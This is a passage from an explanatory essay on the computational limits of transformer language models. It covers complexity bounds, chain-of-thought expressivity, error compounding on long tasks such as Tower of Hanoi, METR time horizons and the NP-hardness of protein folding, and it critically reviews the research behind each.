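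The proof works only for transformers with one layer. With two layers, the first could look up the father and the second could look up his birth date. Peng and colleagues also argue that deeper transformers will fail on large enough versions of some multi-step tasks, but that argument assumes standard conjectures in complexity theory.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, later removed the conjectures. They proved that a transformer with L layers that reads text from left to right cannot compose a chain of functions, with the length of the chain set by L, whenever

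Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Here H is the number of attention heads, d is the number of values that represent each token, p is the precision in bits and n is the length of the input. The theorem is important because unconditional results of this kind are rare, but it is an extremely weak limit on real models. For one layer, the right-hand side is the sixteenth root of n, so the bound would not constrain even a tiny network with Hdp = 1,000 until its input reached 10^48 tokens. For two layers, the right-hand side is the 256th root of n.

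Quanta Magazine presented these results as evidence of "fundamental computational caps" on language models. Peng said more exactly in the same article that a larger model can solve harder problems, but that enlarging the problems makes them too hard again.

### What written steps add

These limits all apply when a model answers in one pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how they change when the model can write t(n) intermediate tokens for an input of length n.

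| Written steps | What the model can then do | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some problems in TC0 | TC0 |
| About log n | Little or nothing more | TC0 |
| About n | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states | Roughly n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Solve every problem in P | P |

A logarithmic number of steps adds so little because a circuit can check every possible chain at once. If the model writes 20 symbols, each 0 or 1, there are only about a million possible chains. Merrill and Sabharwal had placed this case in a slightly larger class than TC0, but the table gives the tighter limit that Kolaitis and Sengupta report.

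With a linear number of steps, swap tracking becomes easy because the model can write the new ordering after every swap, and each ordering depends only on the previous one and one swap from the input. In the proof for the polynomial case, a transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved on its tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to get that position, uses attention to find the last time the machine was there, and copies the symbol it wrote then.

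In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for circuits. With T steps, a transformer of fixed depth can evaluate any circuit with T gates, even if the transformer's internal numbers have a fixed number of bits.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer, and it concerns only what the model can compute, not what training finds. With this construction, the number of steps needed to decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way links grows with the square of the input's length. For an input of 10,000 tokens, the model would have to write on the order of 100 million tokens.

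A model can work through steps without writing them in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before answering. Earlier work it cites found that a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought using as many loops as the chain has steps.

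### Whether some problems need sequential computation

If models need more steps, hardware must be able to run them. Over the past decade, developers have gained computing power mostly by adding processors that work in parallel. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning, decision making and modelling physical systems, will need longer sequences of dependent steps, not just more parallel computation.

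Their example is Sudoku. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but a hundred people can each solve one of the easy ones at the same time. In the hard puzzle, each entry depends on earlier entries, so people working on it together have to wait for one another.

Formally, they call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than some power of the logarithm of n. They call any other problem inherently serial. This definition of parallel is broader than TC0. It includes swap tracking, which needs only logarithmic depth, even though a transformer of fixed depth probably can't do it for every length.

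The best candidates for serial problems are the P-complete ones, to which every problem in P reduces by a highly parallel procedure. The standard example is computing the output of a given circuit on a given input. The natural method evaluates one gate after another. If anyone found a fast parallel method, every problem in P would have one. Theorists believe no such method exists, but this, like P ≠ NP, is unproven.

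Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on diffusion models, which generate an image or text by removing noise over many rounds. If the network that removes the noise is in TC0, the whole process can reliably solve only problems in TC0, however many rounds it runs. This is surprising because the rounds look like a long sequential computation. They converge on a fixed distribution, however, so extra rounds refine the answer without adding new stages of reasoning. The theorem assumes that the network is well trained and that the answer doesn't grow with the problem. It fits reports that image quality stops improving after about 300 rounds.

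The evidence for language models is experimental. Liu and colleagues cite Aggarwal and Welleck, who found on four mathematics benchmarks that one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In a simulated walking task, a network with 8 narrow layers did better than one with 4 layers, each 16 times as wide.

These comparisons support the practical advice to use computation for longer chains. They don't show that the tasks are inherently serial, which is a claim about how difficulty grows with problem size. Liu and colleagues argue that school mathematics problems resemble P-complete circuit problems, but a typical school problem has only a handful of dependent steps, well within the depth of a modern network. They acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most practical instances or give a good enough approximation.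 They also count transformers with a chain of thought among the systems that can solve serial problems. So the hypothesis, if correct, mainly implies that some problems will take a long time to solve however many chips are used.

### The "Hallucination Stations" argument

Sikka and Sikka (2025) draw a much stronger conclusion from a simpler premise in *Hallucination Stations*. They argue that language models, and the agents built on them, cannot carry out or check any task beyond a certain complexity.

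They start by counting the operations that attention requires. An input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, takes about N² · d operations, whatever the tokens mean. On their system, a Llama model with 3 billion weights always performed 109,243,372,873 operations for an input of 17 tokens, whether the request was to explain renewable energy or to solve a small algebra puzzle. If a task needs more operations than the model performs, they say, the model can get it right only by accident.

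They then apply the time hierarchy theorem, proved by Hartmanis and Stearns in 1965, which shows that computers can solve more problems when given more time. For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in n². From this they derive their own theorem, that a language model or agent will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N, whose complexity is n³ or higher. They add as a corollary that one agent cannot in general check another's work on such tasks.

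The premise is sound for a single pass and agrees with the limits above. If a question requires 10^15 operations and a model performs 10^11 before giving a one-word answer, the model has not computed the answer. But the theorem is a much broader claim, and its proof has several gaps.

The hierarchy theorem guarantees that hard problems exist, but it doesn't show that Sikka and Sikka's examples are among them. One example is matrix multiplication, which takes about n³ multiplications by the school method. Two matrices with 100 rows and 100 columns contain 20,000 numbers, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens. Multiplying them takes about a million steps, well within the N² budget that is supposed to rule the task out, which is at least 400 million. Another example is counting the strings of length k that a set of n tokens can form. Listing them would take exponential time, but counting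 them only requires computing n^k.

The paper's example of checking is a claimed shortest route through 20 cities. Comparing it with every alternative would mean examining about 6 × 10^16 routes. A textbook method called dynamic programming, which reuses the best partial routes, needs only about 4 × 10^8 steps, fewer than the number of operations the Llama model used for 17 tokens. Counting operations is therefore the wrong way to find the limit, although a language model wouldn't necessarily carry out the method in one pass, because doing many operations in parallel doesn't make up for a lack of depth. Checking is also not usually harder than solving, since a proposed solution to any problem in NP is by definition quick to check, though confirming that no better route exists is harder.

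The proof's most serious gap is that it compares the task only with the computation used to process the prompt, even though a model runs again for every token it writes. Writing T tokens takes T further passes, and Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a polynomial number of passes is enough to solve any problem in P, which is consistent with the time hierarchy theorem.

Sikka and Sikka say that intuitively they don't expect reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, to escape these limits, and they promise a more rigorous analysis later. Their first reason is that each step still has the same limited complexity. This can't be right as a general objection, because a single step of a Turing machine is far simpler than a pass through a transformer, and long sequences of such steps can compute anything computable. Their second reason is that the budget of reasoning tokens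 is much too small for many complex tasks. This limit is real, but it applies to every computer, since a task that needs 2^n steps soon exceeds any fixed budget as n grows.

Agents weaken the conclusion further because most can write and run programs, which is Fortnow's remedy for models that multiply badly. Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models that multiply correctly may rely on such tools. Attention's limit on computation doesn't apply to the processor that runs the program, so the model needs only enough computation to write the program and use its result. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems and several language models working together can do more than one model alone. But an agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the output is a composite system, so their theorem about agents doesn't apply to the agents that companies build.

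## Tower of Hanoi: whether errors multiply over long chains of steps

Writing out intermediate steps lets a language model carry out computations that need more successive operations than one pass provides, but every step is another chance to make a mistake. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued since at least 2023 that such mistakes doom models that generate text one token at a time. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

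(1 − e)^n,

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller, but he thinks it cannot remove the problem.

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test because its solutions are long but each move is easy. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on the first of three pegs. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving all the smaller disks to the middle peg, moving the largest disk to the third peg, and then moving the smaller disks onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need 2^n − 1 moves.

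Adding disks makes the solution exponentially longer but doesn't make the next move harder to find. In the shortest solution, every other move takes the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cyclic order, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk.

Solving the puzzle with ten disks takes 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, LeCun's formula gives it a 36% chance of solving the puzzle. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, so a 50% chance requires an error rate of about 7 in 10 million moves.

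### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the answer. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide on which LeCun added "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether generation might correct itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from.

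If a model can repair its mistakes, its chance of being on track need not keep falling as the task gets longer. Suppose the model goes wrong with probability e at each step and, once wrong, has a probability r of repairing the mistake at each later step. After many steps, its chance of being on track settles near r/(e + r). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.1, that is about 99%. The puzzle allows such repairs because a player can reach the goal from any legal arrangement of the disks.

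A check that catches 99% of mistakes immediately but never finds the rest is less powerful. It reduces the effective error rate from 0.001 to 0.00001. That raises the chance of solving ten disks to 99%, but the chance of solving twenty is still only about 1 in 36,000.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested how reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, cope as puzzles get larger. The researchers, who worked at Apple, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles:

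- Checker Jumping: red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides.
- River Crossing: pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. It also measured the accuracy of o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

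On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds failed completely. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most attempts were well below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales.

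Long chains can fail badly, but these failures don't fit LeCun's formula. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks, which take 31 moves, almost every time. If that means 95% of attempts, a constant error rate would give about 66% for the 255 moves of eight disks. But from eight disks upwards, almost none of the solutions that Claude tried in its reasoning were correct. It made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, but after move 100 with ten. In River Crossing, it could produce only about four valid moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web. The error rate therefore depends on the puzzle and its size as well as on the number of steps.

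Random sampling alone does not explain the errors. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks when it always chose its most probable token. With ordinary random sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt made no meaningful difference, so failure to discover the method cannot be the whole explanation either.

### Objections and replies

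*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, concludes that the tests failed to separate "reasoning from typing". One objection is that the answers were too long. The prompt required models to write the complete list of moves while exploring solutions and again in the final answer. If each move takes about ten tokens, two copies of the twelve-disk solution take about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit, so failure at that size may have nothing to do with reasoning.

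The critics also pointed out that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules, so a model that failed to solve those puzzles had made no mistake. They also proposed accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves.

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, which removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But they pointed out that with eight disks the first mistake typically came around move 40, long before a model could reach its output limit. In River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. This convincingly answers the claim that output limits and impossible puzzles explain the whole collapse.

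Their reply about programs is weaker. They excluded code because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, and because they wanted to study how models carry out steps. Excluding code is reasonable for that purpose, but it limits what the results can show. A model that writes a correct program has produced a general method for the puzzle, and if it can also run the program, it doesn't need to write out a thousand moves without an error.

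### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that such failures come from mistakes in carrying out a plan, not from an inability to reason. They tested this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. Each turn, the model receives one or more of these words and must look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

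Before running the experiment, they used LeCun's assumptions to calculate how many steps a model can complete with a success rate s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

For s = 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. So when accuracy is already high, gains that look tiny on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. The formula LeCun uses to argue against language models also implies that halving the error rate roughly doubles that length.

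The models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a more than 50% chance of having made a mistake. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model reads. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong answers to the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because training rewards a model for continuing text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

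Self-conditioning, in which each mistake makes the next one more likely, is worse than the independent errors LeCun assumed. The length of the text hardly affected the accuracy of very large models, but earlier wrong answers in the text still lowered it. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the text helped. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

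Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn. Without it, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add more than six numbers with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues caution that their task is much simpler than real work. A sum can also, in theory, be computed in parallel, so adding 2,176 numbers doesn't necessarily take 2,176 dependent steps.

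### Splitting the task and voting

Two months later, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reported a system that solved the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake. The system, MAKER, makes separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each of the 1,048,575 moves. Each call supplies the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting arrangement, which the system passes to the next call.

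No call includes a long history of earlier answers, so self-conditioning has little chance to develop. The error rate for single moves stayed stable as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. Both groups tested o3-mini, but the comparison isn't exact because their prompts and full sets of models differed. It still suggests that the earlier collapse came largely from having to produce the whole sequence in one answer.

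Splitting the task is not enough, because a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would still make about a thousand errors on twenty disks. MAKER therefore samples each move repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other.

To see what this achieves, suppose that each vote is independently right with probability p, and take the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with each other. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, after a + k right votes and a wrong ones. Its probability is p^(a+k) · (1 − p)^a. If we swap right and wrong throughout, we get a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is (1 − p)^(a+k) · p^a. The first sequence is

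(p/(1 − p))^k

times as likely as the second. Every sequence that ends in a correct decision pairs with one that ends in a wrong decision in this way, so this is also the odds of a correct decision. If 99% of votes are right, the odds are 99 to 1 for a single vote and about 970,000 to 1 for a lead of three.

The table applies this formula to all the moves of the twenty-disk puzzle. It shows the chance of making no mistakes.

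| Lead required (k) | 1 vote in 1,000 wrong | 1 vote in 100 wrong | 1 vote in 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98.9% | 0% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97.6% |

LeCun's formula still applies, but e is now the error rate of a decision, not of a single vote. Each extra vote in the required lead divides that rate by a large factor, while the number of votes needed grows only in proportion to the lead. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a task a million times longer would need a lead only two votes larger for the same chance of success. Voting can therefore reduce e without better training.

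The system also has to vote often. If each call produced 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right, so the correct sequence would rarely appear among the votes. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. Sinha and colleagues had found that a majority vote on final answers brought only marginal gains.

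The derivation assumes that the votes are independent. If the model gives the same wrong answer at some step more than half the time, extra votes make the mistake more certain. In a test on 10,000 random moves, two runs never went wrong on the same move. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these repeated errors by discarding replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

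MAKER's success depends on conditions that most tasks don't meet. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps, and in this puzzle a short description of the disks contains everything needed for the next call. The result shows that a process can be reliable even when its individual steps are not, much as error-correcting codes keep computer memory reliable when individual bits fail. It doesn't show that a model could plan an unfamiliar task of that length.

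### Whether AI agents have a half-life

Software projects can't be measured in moves as the puzzles are, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The paper, from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes much of the improvement to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

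In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a version of LeCun's formula to explain these data. In his model, an AI agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human, so its chance of success halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount. If the 50% horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), which equals 80% when t is about 0.32h. Ord called the evidence for a constant risk only suggestive.

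Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit this prediction. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR estimated it at 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

The natural interpretation is that an agent's risk of failure starts high and falls as it gets further into a task. Ord changed his mind and adopted this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which credits an analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted a more general curve in which the risk can rise or fall with time, and the best fit for every model had a falling risk. With typical values for AI agents, the curve implies an 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

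But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR records whether the agent succeeds at tasks of different lengths and fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the results. This method doesn't track how the risk of failure changes during a task. The 50% and 80% horizons are two points on the same curve, so the distance between them depends on its slope. Differences between tasks can affect that slope as much as anything that happens within a task.

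Suppose, for example, that an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on the half of tasks that suit it well and 10 minutes on the half that suit it badly. Its risk of failure is constant within every task. But across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 44 minutes and its 80% horizon about 7 minutes, a ratio of only 0.16. The agent fails most of the long tasks that suit it badly, so its successes on long tasks come mainly from those that suit it well.

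METR's data contain large differences of this kind. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

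Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this ambiguity is general. Whenever the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant risks would produce exactly the same curve, and so would some mixture of tasks with rising risks. The result for Opus 4.5 is therefore good evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but it can't show that the risk declines within a task.

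Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the risk of an error is the same at every step. If it is, the chance that two independent attempts both succeed equals the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long. This holds for both easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for a mixture of them, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If the risk rises during a task, one attempt has that same chance of success at a task less than twice as long, and if the risk falls, at a task more than twice as long.

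When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a declining risk. For the five leading models in METR's original data, the results suggested a rising risk. In the newer data, the conclusion depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes things that the data can't confirm, for example that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. Zhao also considers a simpler explanation, that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people.

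### METR's recent figures

METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected a calculation error in March. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 0.19 |
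| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 0.10 |

The estimated ratio for Opus 4.5 has nearly doubled, although the model is the same, so theories about how agents fail should not depend on the ratio's exact value. Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear success criteria, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones.

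The figures are weak evidence about very high reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's.

Even so, the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that compounding errors impose a fixed limit on task length. According to METR (2026), the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If errors did compound at a constant rate within a task, that rate would have had to halve just as often.

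### A software port with checks along the way

Real projects can also include the checks that LeCun's formula leaves out. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner, who created Bun, used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He now works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent.

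The original program showed what the new one had to do, and Bun already had a large set of automatic tests. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reports that the process also included trial runs and reviews designed to find faults. A mistake in one part of the translation therefore didn't have to ruin the rest, since a failure to compile or pass a test showed that something needed repair.

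According to Sumner's description of the code change, which bubbles.town reposted, the Rust version passed Bun's existing tests on every platform. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used it since a release on 17 June 2026. Sumner says Claude Code starts 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison examined his copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contained an unreleased version of Bun.

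This is one project with unusually good conditions, since most new software has no earlier version to imitate and no complete set of tests. Its result also doesn't measure how often the model made mistakes. The port passed its tests, but it could still contain errors in behaviour that no test covers.

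## Protein structure and satisfiability: NP-hard problems on typical and hardest inputs

The twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about a million moves, but each move is easy to find. For NP-hard problems, no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Protein folding is now one of the best-known successes of machine learning, but some writers had earlier used it as an example when arguing that NP-hardness severely limits what any AI system could achieve.

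### The argument from NP-hardness

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs the argument that, because of computational complexity, even an AI that surpassed every human would change very little. On this argument, most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or worse, so agents can complete only small instances of them. The best agent will therefore manage only slightly larger instances than its rivals, and the slightly larger rewards will make little difference in the long run.

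Gwern is answering, among others, the writer Ramez Naam. Naam observed that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard because the computation required grows steeply with their size. He added that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult, and he thought that designing a more intelligent machine might be too.

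Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks that every premise is doubtful or false. He replies first that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, while people mostly need answers for typical inputs. Programmers routinely use satisfiability solvers to check software, and researchers have found provably shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities. He adds that an approximate answer is often good enough. Researchers found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one.

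People can also change the problem. A self-driving car with worse vision than a human driver can carry laser sensors, and a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor so that robots can always determine their position. Finally, complexity classes ignore constant factors and available resources. Two agents may face the same growth in difficulty, but one may have better code, special chips or a million processors.

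These last two points are weaker than the others. Extra speed lets a method that takes n^2 or n^3 steps handle much larger inputs, but it barely increases the input size that a 2^n method can handle. The case against the argument therefore depends mainly on typical inputs, approximation and changing the problem.

Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large consequences. He calculates from chess ratings that the best program of 2016 would have scored about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and won about 99.8% of five-game matches. Programs have beaten people at chess and Go even though both games are extremely hard in their general forms.

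### Hardness as a limit on any intelligence

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues for taking hardness more seriously in an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He says that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no mathematical definition, but complexity theorists can prove theorems about problems, and these apply to every solver, however clever. Adams proposes using hard problems to confine dangerous AI systems, much as cryptographers use them to protect messages. He also expects such systems to run into many hard problems even if nobody deliberately puts them in the way.

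Adams is right that a superintelligent machine would be subject to the same theorems as everyone else, but his argument gives no reason to expect that the instances it faces would be hard. The problems he lists, such as planning a shortest route or packing a bag, are NP-hard only in the worst case, and instances that arise naturally aren't chosen to be worst cases. Cryptographers, by contrast, choose problems that seem hard on average and generate the instances themselves.

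The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* takes the opposite position, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. In the comments, its author expects that even a superintelligence will be unable to break some ciphers, but doubts that this would protect anyone, since an attacker who can't decode a message may be able to take the computer apart instead.

Hardness results are still useful, because they often warn that a direct approach will fail. For example, exact simulation of large quantum systems seems intractable, which is a good reason to look for approximations. For predicting what an AI system can do, though, the most useful measure is the average difficulty of getting a good enough answer on the inputs that actually occur. NP-hardness proofs rarely provide that measure, so researchers have to study particular problems to find it.

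### Protein folding on a grid

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Most proteins fold into a compact shape that largely determines what they do. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain cannot find this shape by trying all the possibilities. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take more than 10^27 years, but many real proteins of this size fold in seconds or less.

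Levinthal concluded that folding must follow favourable routes instead of searching at random. An efficient method may find the right shape among a huge number of candidates, as Gaussian elimination finds the right parity function, so his count of possible shapes doesn't show that predicting the shape is intractable.

To prove that protein folding is NP-hard, researchers first had to state the problem mathematically. They used a simplified model with only two kinds of amino acid: H, which avoids water, and P, which doesn't. The chain lies on a grid, where neighbours in the chain occupy neighbouring points and no two amino acids share a point. A fold's score is the number of pairs of H's that are next to each other on the grid but not in the chain, and the best fold has the highest score.

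For example, the chain HPPH can take five different shapes on a flat grid, ignoring rotations and reflections. Four of them score zero. The fifth bends the chain into a square, which brings the two H's together and scores one.

In 1998 Berger and Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid. Berger and Leighton's proof encodes the problem of packing items into bins as specially designed chains, so a method that could fold every chain optimally could also solve every such packing problem. Those chains need not resemble proteins found in living cells. Approximation is much easier, even in this model. Hart and Istrail had already found a fast method for the three-dimensional grid that guarantees about three-eighths of the highest possible score.

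### What AlphaFold 2 predicts

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict where its atoms will be once it has folded. It doesn't simulate the folding or search for the shape with the lowest energy. It was trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories had determined over several decades.

The system also uses the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. Suppose two amino acids are far apart in the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, organisms in which the other has become smaller are more likely to survive. Over many generations the two positions therefore tend to change together, and these correlations show which parts of the chain are close to each other in the folded protein.

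In 2020, AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100 overall and 87 in the hardest category, on a scale that roughly measures how many amino acids are close to their correct positions. The organisers regarded scores of about 90 as comparable to laboratory results. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

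This doesn't contradict the 1998 proofs, because evolved proteins are a special subset of possible chains. There are about 10^130 possible sequences of 100 amino acids, and most of them probably have no single stable shape. A cell needs proteins that fold quickly and reliably, so natural selection removes sequences that don't. If finding a protein's best shape meant solving a worst-case packing problem, the protein would presumably get stuck, just as an algorithm would. Evolution also reuses successful shapes, so known structures are a good guide to new ones.

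AlphaFold 2 depends on this history. Its developers report that its accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. This limit comes from a lack of information in the data, and the NP-hardness of the grid model neither predicts nor explains it.

### Altered binding sites, disorder and several shapes

Success on natural proteins does not show how much physics such systems have learned. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this with AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems, which also predict how proteins bind other molecules. One test used an enzyme that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. In one version, the researchers replaced the amino acids of the binding site with ones that should no longer hold ATP. In another, they used bulky amino acids that should fill the pocket. The systems often still placed ATP in the same site, sometimes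 with its atoms overlapping those of the protein.

Basic physics should have ruled out the networks' answers for the altered proteins, which is good evidence that the networks rely partly on remembered patterns. The altered proteins don't seem to be computationally harder than the originals, but they are unlike the training data, so the failure reflects what the networks learned in training.

Other proteins have more than one stable shape. Chakravarty and colleagues (2024) generated hundreds of thousands of AlphaFold predictions for proteins known to switch between two folds. The predictions captured both folds for about 35% of the 92 proteins whose structures were probably in the training data, but for only one of the seven whose structures were not. AlphaFold also tended to give higher confidence scores to the wrong structures.

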